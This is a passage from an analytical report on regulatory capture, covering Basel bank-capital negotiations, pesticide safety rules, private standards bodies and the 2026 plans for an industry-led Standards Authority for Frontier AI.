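*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) uses unusually good data on what regulators wanted. The Basel Committee publishes no minutes, but the trade publication Risk.net had reported national regulators' positions, apparently from leaks. The researchers coded the positions of British, American, German, French and Japanese regulators on 30 issues in Basel II and III, then compared them with the public comments of each country's largest bank, which they call its national champion.

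| Position of the national champion | Regulator opposed the rule | Regulator did not oppose it | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not oppose the rule | 0 | 53 | 0% |
| Opposed it about as much as foreign champions did | 8 | 75 | 10% |
| Opposed it more than foreign champions did | 28 | 8 | 78% |

National champion banks objected to a rule 119 times. Their regulators accepted the rule anyway in 83 of those cases and opposed it in the other 36. Regulators never opposed a rule unless their champion had too, so someone who looked only at the 36 cases might conclude that the banks controlled the regulators. Regulators mostly sided with their champion when a rule would hurt it more than its foreign rivals.

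Haselmann and colleagues doubt that regulators backed the champions to defend the national interest. Small banks' views had no clear effect on regulators once the researchers accounted for the champions' views, and regulators supported the champion just as much in countries where small banks were relatively important. In an analysis of about 1,500 speeches from 2009 to 2016, regulators who had worked for large banks followed the champions most closely. The Committee decides unanimously, and it diluted or delayed 11 of the 30 proposals, especially those that affected the champions unequally.

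The economist Takeo Hoshi disputes this interpretation in *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"* (2023). He points out that nobody knows a proposed rule's exact effects, and that the Committee consults people to learn about them. A regulator and a bank in the same country may see similar information and independently conclude that the rule is a mistake, so a change that appears to dilute the rule may instead correct it.

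The table provides some evidence against this explanation, because regulators rarely objected when a rule caused problems for all the champions. But it does not refute the explanation, since a rule that causes problems for only one country's banks may be a poor fit for that country's banking system. Hoshi suggests an experimental survey to test whether regulators react differently to the same information depending on its source.

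The coding also has weaknesses. Haselmann and colleagues counted a regulator as not opposed if they found no record of its view, and a bank as neutral if it did not comment. The data may also miss objections that regulators made discreetly, because leaks probably cover loud disputes better.

### Whether a crisis loosens the industry's hold

In *Restraining regulatory capture?*, Baker (2010) considered whether the politics of the 2008 crisis could loosen the financial industry's hold on regulation, particularly in Britain and the United States. Basel III allows a test of that idea.

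After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the leaders of the G20 countries took over the agenda and demanded stricter rules. In July 2009 the large banks' lobby argued that requiring banks to hold more assets that are easy to sell would be counterproductive, but it did not persuade them. In 2010 growth returned, public anger weakened and the detailed work went back to the Committee. Lall shows that within months the Committee had accepted several of the lobby's requests, including a broader definition of the assets that would count toward the requirement.

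The Committee had evidence against the lobby's main argument. The lobby estimated that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would reduce economic output by 3.1 percent by 2015. In a joint study, the Committee and the Financial Stability Board estimated the loss at 0.38 percent over five years. A month after publishing that study, the regulators still decided unanimously against significantly higher requirements.

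Lall predicted in *Why Basel II failed and why any Basel III is doomed* (2009) that Basel III would probably fail much as Basel II had. A prediction is better evidence than an explanation made afterwards, but whether this one came true depends on the standard of comparison. The minimum for the safest kind of capital rose from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent, with a further buffer of 2.5 percent. This was less than reformers had wanted but much more than the old rules required. Commain adds that several demanding new rules survived strong industry opposition, and finds that the success of lobbying depended partly on circumstances lobbyists could not control.

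The crisis therefore seems to have weakened the industry's influence for a while and left some lasting gains. But public attention faded at about the same time as decisions moved from the G20 back to closed committees, so it is unclear from this case which change helped the banks more. If attention is decisive, an AI accident may create only a brief opportunity for reform, but governments could prolong it by keeping decisions in an open forum if the choice of forum matters more.

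### Safety rules that favour newer products

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide. Syngenta had once held the patent on that pesticide and been its only seller. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, explains why a company might want its own invention banned. When a patent expires, competitors can sell cheap copies and the inventor's profits fall. If the regulator then bans the old product, many farmers will buy the inventor's newer, patented one.

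Regulators rely on manufacturers for much of the evidence about a chemical's risks. A manufacturer that has invented a replacement for its own product therefore has two ways to get the old one banned. It can reveal evidence of harm, although this may damage its reputation. It can also withhold favourable evidence if a precautionary rule allows a product to stay on the market only when someone shows that it is safe.

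Suppose a company earns $4 million a year from an old pesticide and $20 million from its patented replacement. Banning the old pesticide would end its $4 million but raise the replacement's earnings to $35 million, so the company would gain $11 million a year whether or not the old pesticide was dangerous. Suppose also that one in ten such pesticides is dangerous and that the company knows which. While the old pesticide was under patent, the company would have published any proof that it was safe, so the regulator could reasonably have treated silence as a warning. Once a ban has become profitable, the company stays silent either way, and the regulator can learn nothing from its silence. A regulator that bans every pesticide not proven safe will then ban nine safe ones for each dangerous one.

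The makers of cheap copies could pay for the missing studies. But any maker that did would bear the cost of a study that helped all of them, which is the free-rider problem Olson described.

The regulator in this example sincerely wants to protect the public and applies its rule consistently. Perlman, quoted by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2019), distinguishes this use of information from the capture of "complicit" regulators. It could still count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which refers to the industry's intent, not the regulator's. But an accuser would have to show that the ban left the public worse off. If the new product is safer and farmers can afford it, the company and the public may both gain.

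Perlman tested the theory on American limits for pesticide residues in food from 1996 to 2015. After controlling for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, she found that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes in the limits, which became stricter for older, less profitable pesticides. Companies also petitioned for stricter limits on their own off-patent pesticides and looser limits on those still under patent. Farm groups were no more likely to seek stricter limits on off-patent pesticides than on others, although this comparison is imperfect because farmers benefit from cheap pesticides.

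The petitions are the best evidence of motive. A patent's expiry date has nothing to do with new evidence of harm, so safety alone cannot easily explain why companies would treat products differently before and after it. The changes in the limits are harder to interpret, because older chemicals may be more dangerous in ways that the statistical controls missed.

Perlman's book *Regulating Risk* (2023) extends the research to medicines and to the Codex Alimentarius Commission. In a review of the book, Winslett (2024) reports that the US drug regulator had received about 200 requests since 2000 to determine whether a company had withdrawn a drug because it was unsafe or ineffective. In nine of these cases the company behaved as the theory predicts, and in three it got the decision it wanted. Fear for their reputations may deter drug companies from using this strategy more often. It was more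 common with farm chemicals, whose effects are harder to trace.

Perlman found that Codex tightened standards on off-patent pesticides at least as consistently as the American agency did, although Codex is further from any country's domestic politics and might have been expected to favour the inventors less. The consequences fall heavily on poorer countries. In 2007 Argentina complained at the World Trade Organization that rich countries' residue limits penalised farmers who used older, cheaper pesticides. The National Law Review reports that the Codex pesticide committee, at its 56th session, was still discussing what to do with "unsupported compounds" that were due for review but raised no public health concern.

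Winslett thinks the book's main weakness is that it engages too little with rival explanations and does not show how many trade barriers the theory accounts for. Activists and consumer advocates also wanted stricter pesticide rules, for their own reasons. Their support helps explain how the companies' preferred rules could pass, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the companies contributed.

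### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier developers have a similar information advantage. The nearest equivalent of a patent expiring is the release of a freely downloadable model about as good as one a company charges for. The company might then gain from a rule requiring proof of safety for every model of that ability, because nobody may want to pay to test a free model. But outsiders can examine a downloadable model themselves, so the company has less private knowledge to exploit.

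The newest AI models are usually the most capable, and therefore potentially the most dangerous. A sincere safety regulator would probably start with them rather than with the older models whose removal would benefit their developer. To gain an advantage as the pesticide companies did, a developer would have to persuade the regulator that its safeguards more than made up for its new model's greater abilities.

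Because there are few developers, they can coordinate their lobbying more easily, but one dissenter makes up a larger part of the industry than in banking. Young's findings suggest that disagreements between developers, for example over free release, will strongly affect how successful their lobbying is. Most countries have no frontier developer, so a study like that of Haselmann and colleagues would have few national champions to compare.

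AI also changes much faster than banking. Early decisions in Basel II became hard to reverse partly because banks had spent years building systems around them. An AI rule may be obsolete before companies have invested much in complying with it, which would weaken the advantage of arriving first. But frequent revision favours companies that can afford to take part every time, and the banking studies cannot show which effect would be stronger.

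Hoshi's objection is stronger for AI, because security motives or secret intelligence may cause a government to adopt the same position as its leading developer without any persuasion by the company.

No global AI regulator has a record comparable to the Basel Committee's, so researchers have to combine evidence from several young institutions. They can still test Lall's theory, which predicts that early access should matter more for voluntary codes and technical standards than for a treaty that parliaments must ratify, provided that legislators understand the treaty. Commain's method would suit the successive drafts of the EU code of practice for general-purpose models, but researchers would also need interviews or internal documents to learn what companies asked for before the first draft.

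## Surveys and membership data from private standards bodies

The Basel Committee consists of public officials, however closely they listen to banks, but many other international rules come from organisations outside government. Committees that include many company engineers write technical standards for shipping containers and medical devices, and a private board based in London writes accounting rules that listed companies follow in more than 100 countries. Firms in such bodies have less need to win over a regulator because their own staff help draft the rules.

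### Authority that governments give and authority that private groups build

In *Private Authority and International Affairs* (1999), Cutler, Haufler and Porter argued that firms can hold authority across borders, not just influence. Firms have authority when others accept their decisions as legitimate and follow them even though no government requires them to. Its forms range from informal customs in a trade, through cartels and business associations, to private regimes with written rules and procedures.

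Büthe (2010), in *Private Regulation in the Global Economy*, distinguishes between those who call for private rules, those who make them and the "targets" who are supposed to obey them. These groups can overlap, and the more they do, the less the word "capture" fits, because a firm that writes a rule for itself has no separate regulator to capture. The worry in that case is that governments and the public will rely on the rule as if someone independent had written it.

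Jessica Green's *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014) distinguishes delegated authority, which governments give to a private body, from entrepreneurial authority, which private groups build themselves by writing rules and persuading others to adopt them. Her example of delegated authority is the Kyoto Protocol, under which governments let private auditing firms check whether projects in poorer countries had really cut emissions. Her example of entrepreneurial authority is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a common method for counting a company's emissions. A research institute and a business association developed it, companies adopted it, and ISO later based a standard on it. Green expects private groups to step in when powerful states disagree and no established international body has taken charge of the problem. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI.

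A government can attach conditions to authority it has delegated to a private group, or withdraw that authority. It can do neither when the group built its own authority, although it can still pass a law that overrides the group's rules.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standard is voluntary when ISO publishes it, but it can become nearly compulsory once a law or a trade agreement refers to it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges governments to base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. Peru used this duty to challenge the EU, which allowed only one species, found mainly off Europe and North Africa, to be sold as "sardines". The Codex Alimentarius Commission's standard allowed the name for other species with a qualifier such as "Pacific". In 2002 the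 WTO's appeal judges ruled for Peru. They also held that a standard can count even if the body that issued it did not adopt it by consensus. The duty covers goods, so it may not apply to an AI model offered as an online service.

EU law creates a different incentive. If a company's AI system meets a harmonised standard that the European Commission requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, the company is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show for itself that its method is good enough, so most companies will probably prefer the standard. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it.

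The Commission can refuse to list a standard, and the Act lets it write its own specifications if the standards are late or inadequate. These powers also give anyone alleging capture a benchmark. Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, a statement of the public interest, is hard to meet for a voluntary standard because a private body has no public mandate to betray. Once a law refers to the standard, the law's purpose can serve as the benchmark.

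### Which firms get their way in ISO and in accounting

The best-known evidence on influence in private bodies comes from Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They surveyed American and European firms to find out which ones influenced standards and why. The surveys covered product standards, which ISO and IEC write, and financial reporting standards, which the International Accounting Standards Board in London writes.

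Influence depended not only on money and technical skill but also on how well a country's own standards system fitted the global one. A good fit helps firms because they hear about a proposal early, while it is still easy to change, and because their country arrives with a single agreed position.

Germany and Britain each have one recognised standards body, whose committees mirror those of ISO and IEC. A German firm on the national committee therefore learns what ISO is planning. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and the American National Standards Institute, which represents the country at ISO, has little control over them. As a result, American firms had less influence over product standards than their size would suggest.

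In accounting, American and British firms had the advantage instead. The London board resembles the private boards that already set accounting standards in the United States and Britain, and firms there knew how to deal with such a body. Germany and France had relied much more on the state.

This reversal is the strongest part of the argument because it is hard to think of a general national trait that would help a country's firms in one area and hold them back in the other. If American firms had done badly in both areas, a critic could have blamed something else about them, such as a lack of interest in foreign standards. The size of the American economy would have been enough to explain success in both.

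The evidence is still limited because firms reported their own influence, and they may overstate it or fail to notice when a standard favored them for other reasons. The comparison also covers only a few countries. Even if firms have influence, this doesn't prove capture, because the public may not lose anything if German firms outvote American ones on the dimensions of a screw thread.

Like Lall's account of Basel II, Büthe and Mattli's theory emphasises early information. But they trace it to national institutions rather than personal contacts, and a government could reform institutions more easily.

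### Who writes the formal AI standards

ISO and IEC set up their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Its members are countries, so it has no corporate membership to count. The European counterpart, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC and is preparing the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

Büthe and Mattli's theory predicts that European firms will have the advantage in both committees. But the American standards institute runs SC 42's secretariat, which gives the United States a closer view of the agenda than its fragmented system would normally provide. Large technology companies also have subsidiaries in many countries. A company with offices in Berlin, Paris and Dublin may be able to send experts to three national committees and hear about a proposal from whichever learns of it first. The theory works best for firms that depend on one national body, so it fits the largest AI companies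 less well.

In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 JTC 21 experts and classed them by the organisation they represented.

| Represented | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and consultancies | 55% | 79 |
| Civil society | 9% | 13 |
| Everyone else | 36% | 51 |

Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, and Microsoft and IBM had four each. The Observatory has a cause to promote, but the figures are unsurprising given the cost of attending meetings for years. Grouping consultancies with companies may inflate the industry's share a little, since some consultants work for public bodies or for themselves.

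The count of 143 people does not measure influence, mainly because national bodies vote on the final text. In CEN and CENELEC, a standard needs the support of at least 55 percent of the members voting, representing at least 65 percent of the population of the countries that vote. A company with one expert in each of four large countries therefore has more formal weight than a company with four experts from one country.

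Some experts also have much more influence than others, especially the editors, who turn discussion into text. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), Gealy, who works for the AI safety organisation SaferAI, co-edits JTC 21's risk-management standard. At SC 42 he edits a standard on benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and a preliminary project on the safety of AI models. In a count of experts, he would be one of the few from civil society, but he probably has more say over the wording than most of the corporate experts. The categories are also rough, since Gealy spent fifteen years as an engineer in spacecraft testing and operations at Northrop Grumman and Airbus.

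Companies also disagree with one another. A firm that sells AI systems to hospitals may want its supplier to document a model thoroughly, and the supplier may want to document less, yet both would count toward the 55 percent corporate share. A better test would compare successive drafts with what each participant asked for, as Commain did for Basel III.

### When members join just before a vote

The notorious 2007 vote on Microsoft's file format for Office documents shows why it matters when a standards body's members are counted. Members of ISO and IEC voted on the format under the joint committee to which SC 42 now belongs. Leaving out abstentions, a draft passed if at least two-thirds of the participating members that voted approved it and no more than a quarter of all members that voted opposed it. SC 42's draft standards must meet the same two thresholds.

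In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted to back the format. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, which Microsoft later called a mistake. The Swedish institute annulled the result because one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained. A membership count taken a month earlier would not have shown any of these events.

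The format failed the international vote, with 17 of 32 participating members in favour and 18 of all 69 votes against. To pass, it needed five more participating members in favour and one fewer vote against. After revisions it passed in 2008, with 24 of 32 participating members in favour and 10 of all 71 votes against.

The two thresholds make it easier to stop a standard than to pass one. If 30 participating members vote, eight can block a draft that the other 22 support. If a company has the same 20 percent chance with each national body as it had with each government in the earlier example, it will stop an unwelcome standard about 24 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent when seven governments decide by consensus. Its chance of getting a standard adopted is practically zero. The system is less open to corrosive capture than a consensus body is, but more open to corrosive capture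 than to entry-barrier capture. However, drafting groups that work by consensus make most of the changes long before the final vote.

### The state of the European standards

JTC 21 is late with the standards, which the Commission requested in 2023 and wanted by the end of April 2025. The first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC decided that small groups of experts could finish the most delayed drafts, and that a standard could skip its second vote if it did well in the first. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Gealy was still co-editing the risk management standard in May 2026.

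In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards were late and companies had none to follow. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, and by August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. A company that wanted to put off the duties could have gained from slow committee work. But standards bodies are normally slow, this job was large and unfamiliar, and delay also creates uncertainty for firms that want to sell their systems. Establishing corrosive capture would require evidence that particular participants stalled the work on purpose.

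Small drafting groups save time, but they also concentrate influence among fewer people, which makes the full committee's membership an even weaker guide to who wrote the text.

Frontier developers have less at stake in JTC 21 than the makers of high-risk systems, because the Commission's request did not cover general-purpose models, which the code of practice covers instead. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* describes existing international standards as often abstract, not written with frontier AI in mind and too slow to keep up with it. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when and by whom.

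Governments could supply more of the missing expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed several parallel routes to safety standards, with the government AI institutes at the centre to keep them consistent. In 2026 three frontier developers began planning a body of their own.

### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, but firms that deal with the public generally have to join it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.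 In Green's terms, FINRA has delegated authority.

Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the standards body's funding, because good staff and large-scale testing are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether the public could download it. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

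Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. The developers had reasons to want a predictable process. The government had recently imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and it had asked OpenAI for changes before a release. Both companies thought these steps were excessive.

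The federal plan then stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against an industry standards body. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes the failure of a draft executive order to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. It adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

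If two companies persuaded the White House to drop public supervision, that could be corrosive capture. It would be hard to prove because the accounts rely on unnamed sources and the administration had often said it disliked AI licensing. Zuckerberg may also have feared that his competitors would control the new body, in which case he was objecting to an entry barrier.

People familiar with the discussions told The Information that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already talking before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing (*Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*). OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI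 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a body without government oversight that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, lists three functions: setting standards for tests before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether the Authority would also test models. According to 李, some members of the working group thought that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacked the resources to do all the testing that frontier models need.

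The plan of late September differed from FINRA in the features that make a self-regulator answerable to the public:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, later a condition of US release | Membership rules undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | Exclusion from the US market once tests are compulsory | Not set out |

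Hassabis had proposed delegated authority, but the companies were now planning entrepreneurial authority. Largely the same people would call for the rules, make them and obey them.

On 29 September the White House obtained a separate pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Some were already doing part of this. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The text leaves room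 for later legislation. Meta and Nvidia signed although their chief executives had reportedly opposed the federal body. This is consistent with a preference for weaker oversight, but they may simply have objected to that body's design.

### Skill, speed and supervision

One argument for an industry-funded body is that it could use the companies' money to compete for the few people with the skill to test a frontier model properly. In Laffont and Tirole's model, this would raise *p*, the chance that the agency discovers the truth.

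Speed is another advantage. Hassabis would update the tests every quarter at first, while JTC 21 needed more than two years to bring its first harmonised standard to public consultation. Frequent revisions are useful because a test that every new model passes provides no useful information. But they also give the companies frequent chances to influence the tests. Hassabis would have the body develop the early tests in consultation with the companies and write its own secret tests later.

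The original case also relied on public supervision. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate work to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. This helps to explain why the Treasury chose the SEC, although its staff specialise in securities, not AI. The companies' own September plan has no public supervisor, so this part of the case does not apply to it.

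FINRA has critics even though the SEC supervises it. Kahn quotes its former enforcement chief, who thinks the fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them than pay for compliance. Another complaint is that FINRA, which can label high-risk brokerages "restricted", applied the label to none in the first year. A consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. The firm's line of business profits from brokers' misconduct, but its count used public records that others can check. These complaints suggest leniency, but they do not show that the SEC would have been stricter if it had done the work itself.

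### Who pays the examiner

The most common objection is about funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

The comparison with rating agencies fits the outside auditors that the Authority would certify better than it fits a single standards body, if developers can choose among the auditors. Rating agencies competed for customers, so a bond issuer that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another. A single standards body has no competitor, though a member of a voluntary one could threaten to leave.

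Suppose three auditors each have an independent 70 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in a model. If someone other than the developer assigns one auditor, the flaw stays hidden 30 percent of the time. If the developer can hire all three privately and publish only the most favourable report, the flaw stays hidden unless all three find it, which is about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³), even though every auditor reports honestly.

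An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who chooses and pays pollution auditors can make their reports more truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors hired by factories routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when true emissions were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much the payment mattered on its own. It is also much easier to measure factory emissions than to measure whether an AI model will deceive its users.

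The Council on Foreign Relations' article recommends a similar separation, in which neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested" and industry would pay for shared testing equipment. FINRA guards against capture with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but the article warns that the public members' interests can shift over time too. The Authority would face this problem early. Its working group considered Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's AI standards centre, as possible scientific advisers, although it had not approached everyone on its list.

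### What a body without sanctions can do

Research on other industries gives reason to doubt that a voluntary body can be effective if it cannot punish its members. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, the chemical industry created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared American firms that had joined with firms that had not. Members improved their environmental performance no faster than non-members, and apparently more slowly. One explanation is that poor performers joined to benefit from the programme's reputation and relied on other members to earn it.

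American nuclear operators had more success. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed that one operator's mistake could damage the whole industry, they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. In 1988 the institute harshly criticized the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which contributed to the departure of the company's top executives. But the public regulator had shut the plant down the year before. The institute's criticism mattered more because a government agency could stop the company from operating.

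AI developers have a similar shared interest, since a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all. Whether they also have a public regulator behind them varies by country. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, accepts the practical argument for starting with voluntary tests but wants independent audits and a clear, precise plan for making the tests compulsory.

The Authority would also have to define a frontier model. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were unlikely to face assessment in the first round, and that some people in the industry feared a new barrier to entry. Cohere's chief executive, who accuses the leading American developers of forming a cartel, says the dispute is over "who writes" the guardrails. Hassabis's exemption for models below the threshold would spare most start-ups, but it would not help a newcomer that reached the threshold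 and then had to pass tests its established rivals had helped write.

### How the Authority's standards could spread abroad

Access to the American market is the most direct route. If developers had to pass the tests to release a model in the United States, foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to pass them too. Other governments might then accept the results to save themselves the work, the way many drug regulators rely heavily on the American one. Kahn notes that this would still not cover models that a government builds for its own military. The route also depends on an American law or order, and the Authority planned in September had neither.

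According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, and OpenAI has separately called for US-led standards. Hassabis hopes the American framework will lead to an international consensus. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will probably be reluctant to let an American body with industry funding judge international standards.

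A standard from the three companies would probably not create duties under the WTO agreement on its own, because the agreement defines an international standards body as one open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. The standard would first have to go through an organisation such as ISO. The joint committee above SC 42 allows approved outside organisations to submit finished specifications for a vote. National bodies would then vote on the standard, but only after the developers had settled the main choices.

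Companies can also influence what an existing standard means in practice. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. Assessors need such criteria because they cannot test whether a company has "managed risk appropriately" without knowing what to look for. The more abstract the standard, the more the people writing the criteria decide, and they can do so without a vote at ISO.

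## Negotiation records: governments that speak for their own AI companies

Companies can write technical standards themselves, but in most treaty and trade talks their home governments speak for them. A government may take a company's side because the company lobbied it, because it thinks the company's success is good for the country, or because its own aims happen to match the company's. The delegate's speech could be the same in each case, so a record of what governments said is not enough to tell whether a company captured one of them.

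### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables. They face foreign governments at one table and, at the other, legislators, officials and interest groups at home, who have to accept a deal before it can take effect. Putnam calls this acceptance ratification, even when there is no formal vote. A leader's "win-set" is the range of deals that enough people at home would accept, and two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets.

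A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it also helps a negotiator, who can honestly tell the other side that a concession would fail at home. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

Suppose two governments are negotiating how strict an AI safety treaty should be, on a scale from 0 (no duties) to 100. The country with the leading developers would accept anything up to 60, and the other country would accept anything from 30 upwards. If the negotiators always settle in the middle of the overlap, developers can change the result by persuading legislators at home to lower their limit:

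| Home country's upper limit | Deals both countries accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 to 60 | 45 |
| 40 | 30 to 40 | 35 |
| 25 | None | No treaty |

A developer that wants a weak treaty can lobby so hard that no treaty is agreed, which is not a risk for a developer that wants no treaty.

Putnam expects the groups with the most at stake to have special influence over ratification, as Olson's theory would also suggest. Governments sometimes make this influence official. A 1974 US law committed Congress to vote on trade agreements without amending them and created an elaborate system of private-sector committees to advise American negotiators.

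Companies may also find allies among the foreign governments in a negotiation. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to pursue faster growth, and the United States to free domestic oil prices. Within each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and foreign pressure helped it prevail.

Divisions at home can make an international deal easier to reach. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 percent of people would accept only deal A, 45 percent would accept only deal B, and 10 percent would accept either. Each deal then has 55 percent support over no deal. If 90 percent would accept only A, B cannot win a majority. By the same reasoning, a government whose AI companies disagree with one another has more room to negotiate than one whose companies are united.

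Putnam also expects self-sufficient countries to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains, because they lose less when talks fail. This implies that the United States will often refuse binding AI rules and cite Congress as the reason.

### Rules that move income and rules that follow markets

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that some international rules are meant to take income from one country's firms and give it to another's, although governments usually present such rules as good for everyone who signs them. Their case is the 1988 Basel agreement on bank capital. After the Latin American debt crisis, members of Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, but the banks objected that this would help Japanese rivals that held less. An international rule could raise capital requirements for American banks without giving Japanese banks that advantage.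 Oatley and Nabors conclude that the agreement brought no joint gains, and that the United States obtained it only by using its power in financial markets to take away the option of leaving things as they were.

A country might sign such an agreement to avoid a larger loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs American banks $1 billion a year and Japanese banks $4 billion, and also moves $3 billion of profit from Japanese to American banks. The Americans gain $2 billion and the Japanese lose $7 billion, so Japan would prefer no rule. But if the United States can threaten to shut Japanese banks out of its market, which would cost them $10 billion, Japan will sign. Its signature shows only that refusing would have been worse. Safer banks might still justify the rule, but that benefit would need separate evidence.

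A government acting this way on AI would press for requirements that its own developers already meet and foreign ones do not. It would back these demands by threatening to cut off customers, chips or access to advanced models.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that the governments of large markets set the world's rules. In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay summarising his book *All Politics Is Global*, he counted two such markets, the United States and the European Union. Other countries follow when these two agree. When they disagree, as over genetically modified food, each promotes its own standard in friendly forums, and the rest of the world splits between them.

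Drezner thinks agreement is least likely where domestic groups have invested heavily in the existing rules and cannot easily move to other work. Weaker countries can block action in a body open to all countries, but the large powers can go elsewhere. When the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, looked like an awkward place to govern the internet, the United States and the EU turned to ICANN, a private body that manages internet names.

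In this theory, companies influence international rules mainly through the large states, so capturing Washington would be worth far more than capturing a small government. But Drezner also describes large states overriding industry. After the financial crises of the 1990s, the United States and the EU both pressed for stricter financial standards, although their own financial industries had little enthusiasm for them. In a reply, also in Cato Unbound (2007), Ann Florini objects that Drezner badly overstates the power of states and leaves too little room for companies, campaigners and smaller countries.

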